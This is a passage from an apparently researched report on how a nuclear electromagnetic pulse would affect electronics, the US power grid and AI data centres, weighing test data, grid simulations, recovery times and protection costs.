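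Damage also depends on how long the surge lasts. If a surge is too short for heat to escape, its total energy determines the damage. A surge a tenth as long then needs ten times the power to do the same damage, and about three times the voltage, since power rises with the square of voltage. Once a surge lasts long enough for heat to drain away as fast as it arrives, the damage depends on power, and extra time makes little difference. This theory, known as Wunsch-Bell, worked best for microwave diodes. Savage and colleagues say that no theory predicts damage well in the many newer kinds of semiconductor, and that engineers often cannot tell which part of a machine will fail, or estimate the level at which it will fail to within a factor of ten.

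Faster pulses, by contrast, can cause upset at lower field strengths. Nitsch, Camp and colleagues (2004), in *Susceptibility of some electronic equipment to HPEM threats*, found this when they exposed a computer motherboard to five pulse shapes. Faster pulses contain more high-frequency energy, which couples better into short conductors.

A machine is at greater risk when it is switched on, because its own power supply can provide the destructive energy. A surge lasting nanoseconds can break down an insulating layer or switch on a part that should be off, and the power supply then drives a large current through that layer or part. Savage and colleagues therefore recommend testing equipment while it is running. They also suggest switching equipment off if a pulse is imminent and, better still, unplugging its long cables.

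Rodgers, Firestone and Granatstein note that nearly all chips have some protection against static electricity. A person walking across a carpet can build up thousands of volts and discharge into a circuit board by touching it, so manufacturers add diodes that divert the charge. In a common factory test, a small capacitor charged to 2,000 volts discharges into the chip through a 1,500-ohm resistor, producing a peak current of about 1.3 amperes. A chip that passes could probably withstand what a centimetre of track picks up from E1. But 100 amperes on a network cable, even shared among several wires, is far more than the test covers.

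Sparks can also protect equipment or damage it. Air breaks down at about 1,000 volts across a one-millimetre gap, though very brief pulses need more. A spark at the connector diverts the current before it reaches delicate components, and some manufacturers put small gaps there on purpose. But if the spark jumps deeper inside the equipment, it can send the current through a chip.

Some faults are hard to classify as either upset or damage. A pulse might alter a stored program or calibration setting without stopping the machine, and nobody would notice until the machine used it. A few wrong numbers in an AI training run might also go unnoticed for a while.

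### Tests with radiated fields

Exposing a whole machine to a simulated field costs much more than injecting a surge into one socket, but it is more realistic because the field reaches the case, the circuits and every cable at once.

The EMP Commission exposed four electronic control systems, of the kinds used in power plants and pipelines, to a simulated pulse. It raised the field in eight steps and checked the running equipment after each one. All four systems failed in some way. The failures varied even within a single unit, where one socket might be damaged, another disrupted and a third unaffected. Ethernet components like those in office networks suffered "substantial degradation and damage" from relatively weak pulses. The simulated pulse lasted longer than a real E1, which would tend to make damage more likely, but the simulator was too small to fit long cables, and their absence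 would make damage less likely.

The Commission's telecoms tests are more relevant to data centres. They covered servers, routers, Ethernet switches and the computers that handle internet telephone calls. Some equipment recovered by restarting itself, while some needed new parts, such as Ethernet cards. The public report does not give the field strengths at which the servers failed or the share that failed, so it shows that such damage can happen but not how common it would be.

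The Commission offered a rule of thumb, which it called crude, that once a field is strong enough to cause any failures, doubling it increases the damage about tenfold. The figure varied from one device to another. If it is even roughly right, equipment far from the area of peak field would suffer much less damage. Equipment exposed to half the peak would suffer about a tenth as much.

Other researchers used radio waves or pulses meant to imitate attacks by criminals and terrorists with portable transmitters, and their results do not carry over directly to E1. In the work that Radasky and Savage review, steady radio signals upset some unshielded computers at only 30 volts per metre. Hoad, Carter and colleagues (2004), in *Trends in EM susceptibility of IT equipment*, tested several personal computers in a metal chamber that scatters radio waves in all directions, and the newer ones did not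 begin to fail until about 300 volts per metre. With pulses shorter than 0.2 nanoseconds, upsets began at about 2,000 volts per metre and damage at about 5,000.

Radasky and Savage expect sources like those used in these tests to cause failures at lower peak fields than E1 would, so E1 would not necessarily destroy every computer, even though 50,000 volts per metre is many times higher than these figures. Radio waves at the test frequencies are about as long as the wiring in a computer, so they couple to it unusually well, and a steady signal lasts far longer than E1. The very short test pulses also have more of their energy at high frequencies than E1 does.

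### Tests with injected surges

Metatech, which produced both of these 2010 reports, tested a standard personal computer, a simple Ethernet switch and power-grid equipment for the EMP Commission by injecting surges into them. Each surge rose in 5 nanoseconds and lasted about 50, much like the surge that E1 would produce in a cable. The engineers raised the voltage step by step, tried both polarities and checked the equipment after each surge.

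| Connection | Upset began | Damage began |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet switch | 2,000–2,500 V | None reported |
| Computer's network sockets | 4,500–5,000 V | None reported |
| Computer's serial ports | None reported | 750 V |
| Computer's telephone modem | None up to 8,000 V | None up to 8,000 V |
| Computer's mains plug | None reported | None reported |

The switch had eight sockets, and a surge into one stopped them all until someone turned the power off and on. Rebooting the computer also cleared its network faults. Its two serial ports, an old type of connector for modems and instruments, failed permanently. One was built in and the other was on an expansion card. Savage and colleagues later give the serial ports' threshold as about 500 volts rather than 750. The tests covered only one computer and one switch, so they cannot give a failure rate.

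Metatech also tested two industrial controllers, small computers that operate machinery such as pumps and valves. One lost an output at 1,000 volts. Its network socket failed at 4,500 volts, but only when the surge was negative. The other controller's socket failed at 7,000 volts. Savage and colleagues conclude from these and other tests that damage typically begins at several thousand volts, though some equipment fails below 1,000 and some survives everything the test generator can produce.

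Longer surges do more harm at the same voltage, as the heating theory predicts. Radasky and Savage report that surges lasting around 100 microseconds can damage power supplies and network cards from 500 volts, though 2,000 to 4,000 volts is more typical. These surges last thousands of times longer than those in the table, which may explain why the mains plug was undamaged. When the pulse hits a long cable from the side, the E1 surge can last longer, but still far less than 100 microseconds.

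Ordinary computers have some resistance to E1, partly by coincidence. Manufacturers test equipment against the brief surges that switches and motors create in nearby wiring, and the standard test surge also rises in 5 nanoseconds and lasts 50. Most commercial equipment has to withstand no more than 2,000 volts. Apart from the serial ports, everything the Commission tested performed as its manufacturers claimed, but E1 can induce a higher voltage in a cable than the equipment was designed to withstand.

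These tests could understate or overstate the damage from a real pulse. An injected surge enters through one socket, while a real pulse would hit every socket at once. The samples were often new, and nobody knows how years of use affect how well they withstand a surge. Checks after each surge can also miss subtle faults. But injecting 5,000 volts into a socket assumes that the cable would pick up 5,000 volts, and many indoor cables would pick up less.

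### Surge protectors

An ordinary surge protector may be too slow for E1. Llanes, Halligan and colleagues injected surges lasting tens of nanoseconds into protectors used in American electricity substations, testing them in two arrangements (*Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Effects on Transient Voltage Surge Suppressors*, Sandia, 2020). The protectors worked adequately against surges lasting microseconds, like those from lightning, but not against surges like those from E1, and the team advised against relying on them.

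One likely weakness is the wire that connects a protector to the circuit. A changing current in a wire produces a voltage *V* = *L* × d*I*/d*t*, where *L* is the wire's inductance, about 0.1 microhenries for 10 centimetres. A current that climbs to 100 amperes in a microsecond produces 10 volts across that wire, which does not matter, but the same climb in 5 nanoseconds produces 2,000 volts, which the equipment receives even if the protector works perfectly.

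Protection can work when it is close enough to the port. Metatech recorded a surge entering a grid relay whose port had a built-in varistor, a component that conducts only at high voltage. The varistor cut off the voltage while the surge current was still flowing. The Sandia result is therefore a warning about lightning protectors and doesn't rule out other protection against E1.

### How old the evidence is

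Most of these tests are at least twenty years old. In *Susceptibility of personal computer systems to electromagnetic pulses with double exponential character*, Camp and Garbe (2004) compared several generations of computer, but the newest had a Pentium III, a processor from 1999, and the boards were tested without cases. A technical report from the IEC (2004) on the effects of the pulse drew largely on tests of even older equipment, which was less sensitive than the electronics of 2004.

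Idaho National Laboratory's *Strategies, Protections, and Mitigations for the Electric Grid from Electromagnetic Pulse Effects* (2016) reported that much of the test data was decades old and often came from equipment that was switched off. It listed among the unknowns whether some types of chip are more vulnerable than others, and concluded that there were "more unknowns than knowns". The report covers the power grid, but the same gap in knowledge applies to computers.

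Since the main tests, transistors have continued to shrink and operating voltages to fall, which makes chips more delicate. But the serial port, the weakest point on Metatech's computer, has largely disappeared from ordinary machines, and optical fibre has replaced copper on many of the longer links in data centres. Hoad and colleagues also found that newer computers performed better, so each generation is not necessarily more fragile than the last. Faster machines need better cases and circuit boards to control their own radio noise, and these help to keep outside fields out.

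### What this means for AI servers

An AI accelerator packs billions of transistors into a few square centimetres and runs most of them at less than a volt, so a disturbance too small to affect an older chip might flip a bit. It also draws a very large current from a converter that steps down a much higher voltage. If a surge destroys the converter, that higher voltage may pass straight to the chip. An accelerator can therefore burn out even if it picks up little of the pulse itself.

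A chip's surroundings help protect it. The tracks on its circuit board are short and close to their return paths, and the board usually sits in a metal case inside a metal rack. Most of the energy in the standard E1 pulse is at frequencies below about 100 megahertz, where the waves are at least 3 metres long. Waves that long leak poorly through ventilation holes a few millimetres wide. However, cables carry the surge through the case, and an open door or a badly fitting panel also weakens the shielding. The EMP Commission found that the metal boxes around outdoor control equipment, built mainly to keep out rain and thieves, typically gave little protection.

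Optical links replace some of the cables most vulnerable to the pulse, but the electronics at both ends still need protection and power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Effects of Electromagnetic Pulses on Communication Infrastructure* (2024) notes that long-distance fibre-optic cables resist the pulse better than metal lines but depend on powered repeaters to boost the signal. Every data centre also still uses copper to bring in power, link nearby machines, connect the network that staff use to manage the servers, and join the cooling system to its sensors and controllers.

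The equipment at the ends of those copper runs is probably more vulnerable than the accelerators. Network sockets and industrial controllers failed in the tests, and there is no physical reason to expect a well-enclosed chip with short connections to fail before them. An accelerator in an ordinary building seems more likely to crash than to burn out, unless the field is near its peak or a damaged power converter also destroys the chip. This is an inference from older and simpler machines, which is not enough evidence to estimate a percentage.

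A large training run could stop even if the pulse upset very few of its servers. Suppose a run uses 5,000 servers, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being upset. The chance that all of them keep working is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent, so the pulse would almost certainly interrupt training. If it instead damaged one server in a thousand, the operators would have five to replace, which is routine at a site of that size. Lasting harm to the computing equipment as a whole would require a much higher failure rate.

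None of the studies described above includes a pulse test on an AI accelerator or on a modern server built around one. Such a test looks feasible, since a rack is far smaller than the missiles and aircraft that military simulators were built to hold. The test would need to run a real training job and include the power feeds and copper cables, because a bare chip would lack the parts most likely to let the surge in. The results might stay secret, since governments classify much of the work on E1, according to Savage and colleagues, partly to conceal how strong a pulse their own military systems can survive.

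## What would the pulse do to the power grid, and for how long?

The pulse could black out a grid in two ways. E1 can disable the electronics that control the grid, and E3 can drive currents through long power lines, disrupting transformers and lowering the voltage. Most specialists accept that either could black out several American states. They disagree about whether the whole country would lose power, and whether power would return in days or years.

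The dispute is mainly about the United States, which has three largely separate grids, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections. Each has power stations, a transmission network that carries electricity long distances at high voltage, and distribution lines that deliver it to streets and buildings. Substations join these parts and contain the transformers and switches.

### E1 and the controls

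Protective relays monitor the current and voltage of every transmission line. When a relay detects a fault, such as a tree touching the line, it trips a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line. Old relays are electromechanical, but new ones are small computers. Long cables connect these computers to instruments around the substation, and E1 can drive a surge through the cables.

A relay hit by a surge might disconnect a healthy line, or it might stop responding and leave a faulty line connected. If many lines disconnect at once, the power they carried shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. The north-eastern blackout of 2003 spread this way. It began with overgrown trees touching power lines and left about 50 million people without electricity.

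In tests by Savage and colleagues, two electromechanical relays survived surges of 8,000 volts. A modern relay malfunctioned when a 3,200-volt surge entered its serial port, and it worked properly again only after someone switched it off and on. Brief surges like those from E1 did not damage it, even at the highest level available. But surges lasting 50 microseconds destroyed a socket on the relay and another on a companion control unit at a generator setting of only 600 volts.

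The pulse can also affect the lines themselves. A large enough surge jumps across an insulator as a spark, and the line's own current may follow the spark and damage the insulator. Savage and colleagues calculated that surges this large, hundreds of thousands of volts, would be uncommon. But a distribution line has many insulators, and the whole line can fail if one does.

### E3 and the transformers

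E3 changes so slowly that it acts like a battery connected in series with each long line. A field of 10 volts per kilometre pointing along a 300-kilometre line produces 3,000 volts.

These 3,000 volts are small compared with the line's normal voltage, which may be several hundred thousand volts. But a nearly steady current is limited only by the resistance of the wires, transformer windings and earth connections. Assuming a total resistance of 5 ohms, the current is 3,000/5 = 600 amperes, or about 200 in each of the line's three wires. It flows along the line, down through a transformer to the ground, and back up through the transformer at the other end.

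Doubling the line's length less than doubles the current, because a longer wire has more resistance. If 3 of the 5 ohms are in the wires, a 600-kilometre line would have 6,000 volts and 8 ohms, giving 750 amperes rather than 1,200.

A transformer passes power from one winding to another through a steel core. On the American grid, the core's magnetism goes through 60 cycles a second, reversing direction twice in each. To save steel, designers make the core just large enough for the normal peaks in magnetism. A steady current pushes the magnetism in one direction, so during part of every cycle the core saturates, meaning it reaches the most magnetism it can hold. The winding then draws a large spike of current.

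The spikes distort the smooth wave of the supply, which can make relays disconnect equipment that is working normally. Magnetism also leaks out of the core and heats the metal around it, and the transformer absorbs far more reactive power. This is power that flows back and forth between generators and magnetic fields without doing useful work, and carrying it lowers the voltage along the lines.

Once the voltage falls far enough, the drop can cause further drops. Electric motors slow down and draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. Generators reach their limits and disconnect, and relays wrongly register the low voltage and high current as a fault. This voltage collapse can black out a region even if the currents damage no transformers.

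Solar storms cause the same kind of current. In March 1989 one brought down the Hydro-Québec grid in 92 seconds and cut off six million customers, according to the executive summary of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's pulse study (2010). The electric field probably peaked at about 2 volts per kilometre, far below the usual estimates for E3. The storm also destroyed a large transformer at a nuclear power station on the American east coast, but most of Quebec had electricity again within about nine hours.

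### The case for a long national blackout

The EMP Commission expected an attack to bring down a large part of the American grid and thought repairs could take months or years. It argued that E1 would arrive first and disable relays and controls, leaving transformers unprotected when E3 drove damaging currents through them. Operators could not restore full supply until replacement transformers arrived.

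Metatech then wrote a series of technical reports for Oak Ridge. The executive summary warned that major parts of the grid could be without power for months or longer. Its figures of more than 300 large transformers at risk and blackouts affecting over 130 million people come from a simulation of a once-in-a-century solar storm, not a nuclear pulse.

Studies of E1 alone had mostly reached milder conclusions. Savage and colleagues list four:

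- An Oak Ridge programme that ran from 1983 to 1992 expected some local outages.
- A study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 1993 found that several pulses could cause major outages.
- A second Livermore study, in 1995, found that the pulse could make power networks unstable.
- Metatech's own quick study for the Commission, in 2002, found that regional outages were possible under some conditions.

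The forecast of a long national blackout is therefore right only if E1 is accompanied by heavy damage to transformers, or if recovery is so slow that damaged controls keep the grid down for months.

### EPRI's simulations

In 2016 EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, began a three-year project with more than 60 American utilities. It simulated a single explosion at each of 11 hypothetical places. Its first results (EPRI 2017) found that E3 would put between 3 and 14 transformers at risk of damage from heat. A transformer counted as "at risk" if part of it might get too hot, which would not necessarily stop it working.

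The number is low mainly because E3 lasts only minutes, and a large current takes time to heat a heavy piece of metal. EPRI calculated the temperature of the hottest spot second by second. The limit for windings ranged from 180°C for a transformer in good condition to 140°C for one in poor condition.

Some of EPRI's assumptions exaggerate the danger. EPRI did not know the design of every transformer, so it ran each one through all its heating models and kept the highest temperature. It also assumed that the grid kept running. A voltage collapse would remove the alternating supply that overheats a saturated transformer, so a blackout might save some transformers.

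EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) repeated the work with 89 heating models instead of 5. It also tried a field based on newer US Department of Energy figures of 25 volts per kilometre for current threats and 50 for possible future ones. The grid model contained tens of thousands of transformers, and the table gives the lowest and highest results across the 11 places.

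| Peak field and assumptions | Transformers at risk |
|---|---|
| 35 V/km, original 5 heating models | 3–21 |
| 35 V/km, all 89 models | 13–49 |
| 35 V/km, 88 models, without the most vulnerable design | 3–21 |
| 35 V/km, all 89 models, every transformer in good condition | 0–11 |
| 25 V/km, newer field, all 89 models | 0–1 |
| 50 V/km, newer field, all 89 models | 2–8 |

One vulnerable design accounts for most of the increase from 21 to 49. How common that design is matters a good deal, because the calculation allows for any transformer having it. The peak field alone is a poor guide to the damage. The weaker field of 35 volts per kilometre did more damage than the field of 50 volts per kilometre, because it covered a much larger area and changed direction over time.

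Voltage collapse was a more serious problem. EPRI's *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* (2017) modelled 112 seconds of the grid's response, including the behaviour of motors, generators and some relays. In 5 of the 11 cases, the simulation broke down because so much generation and demand had disconnected, which EPRI treated as a sign of collapse. EPRI estimated that each blackout would cover several states or more, but less than the whole Eastern or Western grid. Two of the other six might involve a local collapse, and all 11 cases lost a significant amount of generation and demand.

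This study left out damage from E1 and the effects of the distorted supply on relays. Both could make a collapse larger.

The final report, in April 2019, added E1. It combined models of the surges in substation cables with laboratory tests of relays. Horton, who led the work, told the Department of Energy that relays had failed at lower injected voltages than the team expected, and that the modelled surges were higher than expected. But relays withstood direct exposure to a field better than expected. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, a moderately strong E1, with a peak field of 25,000 volts per metre, could disrupt or damage about 5 per cent of the relays at the ends of transmission lines in an interconnection. A more severe one, with a peak of 50,000 volts per metre, could affect about 15 per cent.

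EPRI (2019) concluded that E1 and E3 together could cause a regional blackout but not a national one. It expected recovery to take about as long as it does after other large blackouts if utilities had installed protection against E1.

### The objections to EPRI's work

Later in 2019, specialists from the military, government, academia and industry published the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report*. They praised the relay tests but thought that EPRI had chosen mild scenarios and drawn conclusions about the whole grid from a study that covered only transmission.

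Their main objection to the E3 results is that EPRI assumed too weak a field. The EMP Commission had recommended planning for 85 volts per kilometre, based on measurements from the Soviet tests of 1962. EPRI used 35, from a Los Alamos model that the task force said was unpublished and had not been independently reviewed. A field of 85 volts per kilometre would drive about 2.4 times as much current through the same lines, and many more transformers might exceed their temperature limits.

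The later EPRI results only partly resolve this. They show that a stronger peak field over a smaller area can do less harm than a weaker one over a larger area, and the Department of Energy's figures for E3's long heave phase are well below 85 volts per kilometre. But none of EPRI's published heave-phase runs used a field that strong, let alone over an area as wide as that of the Los Alamos field. EPRI did test a blast-phase field of 80 volts per kilometre and found no overheating, because that phase lasts only about 12 seconds.

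The task force also pointed out that nobody had tested large transformers at the currents in question, so EPRI's reassurance rests on calculation. Forecasts that hundreds of transformers would fail rest on calculation too. Solar storms have damaged transformers even though their fields are much weaker than the pulse's, but a storm can send many pulses of current through the same transformer over hours or days, giving heat and wear time to build up.

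The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force compared EPRI's relay test results with the Commission's. The Commission's tests found malfunctions and some damage at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, but EPRI's relays failed at 15,000 to 80,000 volts. EPRI did not name the models it tested, so outsiders cannot tell how well those models represent the million or more relays on the American grid.

Some of this gap may come from how the testers reported voltage. A surge generator may produce a much lower voltage than its setting once it is connected to a relay. In one example from Savage and colleagues, a setting of 5,500 volts produced only 3,200 volts at the socket. If EPRI reported settings and the Commission reported voltages at the socket, the results would be closer than they appear. They would still differ by more than a factor of two, but differences between relay models could easily explain that.

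The objection to EPRI's stability test is harder to answer. To see whether E1 alone could destabilise the grid, EPRI simulated disconnecting 215 line ends, a random 1 per cent of the roughly 21,500 affected. The simulated grid did not collapse, but EPRI acknowledged that a single run could not settle the matter. A different 215 might have included several lines serving the same city, and nobody knows whether 1 per cent is the right share to disconnect.

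The task force also doubted EPRI's estimate that the Eastern grid would lose 27,870 megawatts of demand, about 40 per cent of the loss in the 2003 blackout. It is hard to see why thousands of simultaneous relay faults would cause a smaller loss than a few trees touching power lines did in 2003. But the comparison does not prove the estimate wrong, because the 2003 blackout depended on where the first lines failed and on operators who did not realise what was happening.

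The task force also argued that the grid might be unable to protect its own transformers. An alternating-current circuit breaker extinguishes its electric arc when the current passes through zero. If E3 adds a large enough steady current, the total may never reach zero, and the breaker may fail to interrupt it. E1 may also have disabled the relay that tells the breaker to open. The two parts of the pulse could therefore plausibly do more damage together than separately, and EPRI's transformer studies do not model this interaction. But those studies assume that the transformers stay connected throughout E3, so a breaker's failure to disconnect them would not by itself invalidate the heating results.

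The two sides also have different interests. Utilities help to fund EPRI and would have to install any protection that regulators required. The task force's review relies heavily on the work of the Commission and its contractors, and defence planners prepare for bad cases. These differences don't show who is right, but they help explain why one side calls a scenario reasonable and the other optimistic.

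### Rabinowitz's doubts

Rabinowitz, writing long before these studies, thought even a regional blackout was unlikely. He estimated that E1's peak would average about 3,000 volts per metre over an area the size of the United States, and argued that the grid already survives worse from lightning. Lightning once put 5 million volts on a 110,000-volt line in Arkansas without serious consequences. He also argued that E1 would raise the voltage on all the wires of a line together, so the voltage difference between them would be too small to cause a spark.

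Comparing E1 to lightning is reasonable for transmission lines, which are built to withstand strikes. The comparison is less convincing for the whole grid, because lightning hits one place at a time, while E1 would reach thousands of substations at once. It also does not apply to modern relays, which can fail at a few thousand volts.

He says little about E3 in his paper. He gives an upper limit for its field of 0.1 volts per metre, or 100 volts per kilometre, which is above even the Commission's figure. He compares E3 with solar storms but does not work out what it would do to transformers. His arguments therefore weaken the case for widespread damage from E1 but barely address the danger of voltage collapse.

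### Later grid models

Later research has tried to model the two routes to a blackout together. *Modeling Framework for Bulk Electric Grid Impacts from HEMP E1 and E3* (Pierre, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2021) simulated 1,000 attacks on a small artificial grid that engineers use to test software.

For each attack, the team at Sandia National Laboratories calculated the surge at every relay, then drew a random number to determine whether the relay would keep working, need a restart or suffer permanent damage at that voltage. The simulation removed whatever had failed, added the reactive power that E3 would make transformers absorb, and modelled the resulting cascade. It then restored everything that was undamaged and calculated how much demand the grid still could not meet.

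The last step is useful because it separates a blackout from the shortage that remains after operators restart the grid. Pierre and colleagues presented a method, not a forecast, and said that researchers still had much to learn about how individual components fail. They deliberately combined strong versions of E1 and E3 that a single explosion would not produce together.

The electric fields used as inputs to such models are also uncertain, and a more detailed grid model cannot remove that uncertainty. Lee and Overbye (2018) noted in *Comparing the Impact of HEMP Electric Field Waveforms on a Synthetic Grid* that grid studies had relied on two E3 waveforms, with peaks of 24 and 40 volts per kilometre, until a new report added six more.

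### How long would recovery take?

Restarting a grid after a total blackout is slow even when nothing has broken. Most power stations need electricity to start up, so operators begin with a few that can start without it and use them to supply others, reconnecting lines and customers in stages. After the 2003 blackout, most customers had power again within two days.

A pulse would make this harder because operators rely on communications and remote controls that E1 might have damaged. Crews would have to visit substations, find the faulty relays, fit new ones and program them. The task force notes that EPRI did not examine whether there would be enough spare relays, trained engineers or fuel. After a second attack, repairs could use up the remaining spares.

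EPRI's forecast of a normal recovery therefore depends heavily on its condition that protection against E1 is already in place. In 2019, utilities were preparing to try out that protection at 12 to 14 substations, according to *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing from EEI, the trade body for American investor-owned utilities. *Hardening the Power System from HEMP and IEMI*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, puts the number of high-voltage substations in the United States at more than 9,000. Unless utilities have since protected far more substations than those in the trials, the forecast describes a better-protected grid than the one that exists.

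Large transformers are the slowest part to replace. They are built to order, often abroad, and can weigh hundreds of tonnes. In 2010 Oak Ridge expected a wait of more than a year. The wait has since grown because demand for electrical equipment has risen faster than supply. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average delivery time in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks (about two and three-quarter years) for those that connect power stations to the grid.

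The effect on the grid therefore depends heavily on how many transformers are lost. American utilities share spares through several schemes and can often reroute power around a missing transformer. They might cope with losing 20 spread over several states, though some places could face rationing. If 300 were lost, orders for replacements would join a queue that is already years long. The wait might be shorter in an emergency if governments gave these orders priority and factories dropped special designs, but factories cannot quickly double their output.

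The published evidence suggests that a single pulse would most likely cause a blackout across several states. Power would probably return to many places within days or weeks, with longer shortages where controls or transformers had failed. A national blackout lasting a year would require a stronger or wider E3 than EPRI modelled, much heavier damage to controls, or more than one explosion. The published studies neither rule this out nor show that it is likely.

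### Would 90 per cent of Americans die?

The most frightening claim about the pulse is that it would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans within about a year, mainly through hunger, disease and the breakdown of society. EPRI Journal's *From Doomsday to Reality* (2017) links this claim to 2015 testimony to Congress by Peter Pry, who ran an advisory group on the pulse.

The figure is older than that and comes from a novel. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's *One Second After*, then unpublished, in which 90 per cent of Americans are dead a year after an attack. Bartlett asked William Graham, the chairman of the EMP Commission, whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was in the correct range. He said that the country had no experience of such a loss, but that a basically rural economy could probably support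 about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

This was an expert's rough guess, not the result of a model. It is close to the American population of 1860, about 31 million, but that is no reason to treat 30 million as the most the land could support without a grid. By 1900 the country had 76 million people, and very few of them had electricity at home. They did have working animals, wells and farming skills that most Americans now lack, so a modern population would not necessarily cope as well.

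The claim also depends on nearly the whole country staying without power for a year and getting little help from abroad. Real blackouts provide only limited evidence about such an extreme case. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, some homes had no electricity for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about the first six months, or about 0.1 per cent of the population. Ships and aircraft brought the island food, fuel and repair crews, but it would be much harder to supply a country of more than 300 million this way.

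There is no good evidence for a 90 per cent death rate, but a long national blackout could still kill a very large number of people, because water, food distribution and hospitals all depend on electricity.

### What protection would cost

Utilities can protect relays with shielded and properly earthed cables, fast surge protectors, filters and optical fibre. They can also improve the small buildings that house the relays. In Horton's tests, a building with metal on all six sides performed best and gave adequate protection. Keeping spare relays in a safe place would help utilities replace any that still failed.

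The simplest way to protect transformers is to reduce the steady current through them. In the earlier example, adding a 5-ohm resistor to the path would double the resistance and halve the current from 600 to 300 amperes. A capacitor in the transformer's connection to earth would block the steady current almost completely while letting alternating current pass. Engineers have to check the effect on the rest of the grid, since blocking the current in one transformer can send more through its neighbours. Utilities can also install systems that disconnect some customers when the voltage falls, to keep the power on for everyone else. These systems are automatic because human operators would probably be too slow.

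Estimates of the cost of protecting transformers vary widely. The Secure the Grid Coalition (2025), a campaign group, told the US government that a particular commercial blocking device could protect about 6,000 high-risk transformers for roughly $4 billion, or about $670,000 each. The group also claimed that the devices would save around $10 billion a year by preventing losses from ordinary solar activity. At that rate they would pay for themselves in about five months, yet few utilities have bought them. The losses may fall on other companies, or the estimate may be too high.

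The EMP Commission's 2008 estimates were much lower, at $75 million to $150 million for switchable resistors on the most important transformers and $250 million to $500 million to protect the relays and sensors on major transmission equipment. Spread over 9,000 substations, $500 million is about $55,000 each. That seems low for a site with many relays and long cables, though the Commission expected utilities to add much of the protection when they replaced old equipment anyway.

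Oak Ridge's summary put the cost of protection at less than 20 cents a year for the average household. The United States has around 140 million household customers, so they would pay less than $28 million a year in total and take more than 140 years to raise $4 billion. Businesses would pay a share too, but the 20-cent and $4 billion estimates are still very unlikely to cover the same work.

Military-style protection would cost far more. Horton told EPRI Journal that it was very expensive and had not been designed for substations. Utilities therefore wanted to know which cheaper measures worked, and whether they interfered with normal operation, before regulators required any protection.

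The question of who pays has also slowed progress. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* describes what George Baker, an engineer who had advised the EMP Commission, told a Senate committee in 2019. He said federal rules let transmission companies recover the cost of protection from customers, but power stations had no similar arrangement. A utility could therefore protect its substations and still have no electricity to send through them, because the power stations had failed. Companies also worried that future rules might make early investments obsolete.

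## Could an AI data centre keep running, and what would protect it?

A blackout does not stop a data centre at once, because batteries and generators take over. But E1 would reach the grid and the backup equipment at the same instant, and few published tests show how the backup equipment would be affected. After a strong pulse, an ordinary AI data centre would probably lose the job it was running. Some sites might restart on their own power within hours, while others would have to wait for parts.

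### From the outer walls to the racks

The walls weaken E1 before it reaches the wiring inside. CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) gives rules of thumb for how much different building materials weaken it, and a worst-case voltage of about 20,000 volts on an indoor cable when the building provides no shielding. The table below scales that voltage for each type of building. The last column assumes a fifth of the peak field, which is still about twice the average over the exposed area in Savage and colleagues' example.

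| Building | Shielding | Indoor cable, full peak field | Indoor cable, a fifth of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 dB | 20,000 V | 4,000 V |
| Masonry | 5 dB | 11,000 V | 2,200 V |
| Concrete, no windows | 10 dB | 6,300 V | 1,300 V |
| Metal siding, no windows | 20 dB | 2,000 V | 400 V |
| All metal, no windows | 30 dB | 630 V | 130 V |

Large data centres tend to have few windows and walls of concrete or metal panels, so 10 to 20 dB of shielding is a reasonable guess. In the tests described earlier, an Ethernet switch froze at 2,000 to 2,500 volts. A lot of network equipment in a concrete data centre could therefore freeze where the pulse is strongest. In a metal-clad data centre where the pulse is closer to typical strength, the voltage on indoor cables might have no noticeable effect. Cooling vents and open loading doors would make both cases worse.

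Cables from outside can carry the pulse past the building's walls. CISA's worst case for an overhead power line is a surge of about 300,000 volts, and burying the last stretch reduces what the cable picks up by more than a factor of ten. A large site usually has its own substation, whose transformers and heavy switches can withstand lightning surges. The substation's digital relays are more vulnerable, and if they tripped falsely, the site would be cut off from the grid until someone reset or replaced them. E3 could also overheat large transformers, both at the site and on the grid.

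Inside the building, switchgear distributes the power. For *EMP Testing of UL489 Circuit Breakers* (2022), Bowman, Baca and Guttromson sent simulated E1 surges through ten small breakers at Sandia, at levels equivalent to more than 300,000 volts. They found no permanent damage. One breaker tripped once, but the team could not reproduce the trip. The breakers did nothing to block the surge, which passed through to whatever was connected behind them. The tested breakers were rated at 5 to 60 amperes, while a data centre's main breakers carry thousands and often have electronic controls, so the results may not apply to them.

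The batteries belong to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Battery cells are simple and probably robust, but the electronics that charge them and convert their direct current to alternating current are a bigger worry. In a double-conversion UPS, all the power always passes through these electronics, so a spike from the grid does not go straight to the servers. CISA's *Resilient Power Best Practices for Critical Facilities and Sites* (2022) recommends this type and suggests that it can eliminate the E1 problem on a power circuit. CISA was less confident in its 2019 guidelines, because the UPS itself needs protection from surges and may be vulnerable to the distorted supply that E3 causes. *Managing for the threat from Electromagnetic Interference*, a paper from the equipment manufacturer ABB, claims that the pulse would ruin the UPS and stop the generator from starting. The damage would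 probably vary from one model to another.

CISA's 2022 guide reports that E1 damaged the control electronics of some unprotected backup generators in limited tests. Government tests on portable diesel generators found no problems, but those generators had no cables attached, and most large sites use fixed generators. Cables matter because an automatic transfer switch, which moves the site from grid to generator power, can connect the generator's electronics to the long power line outside. Large sites have many generators and can usually run without one or two, but if they all have the same controller and wiring, they might all fail together.

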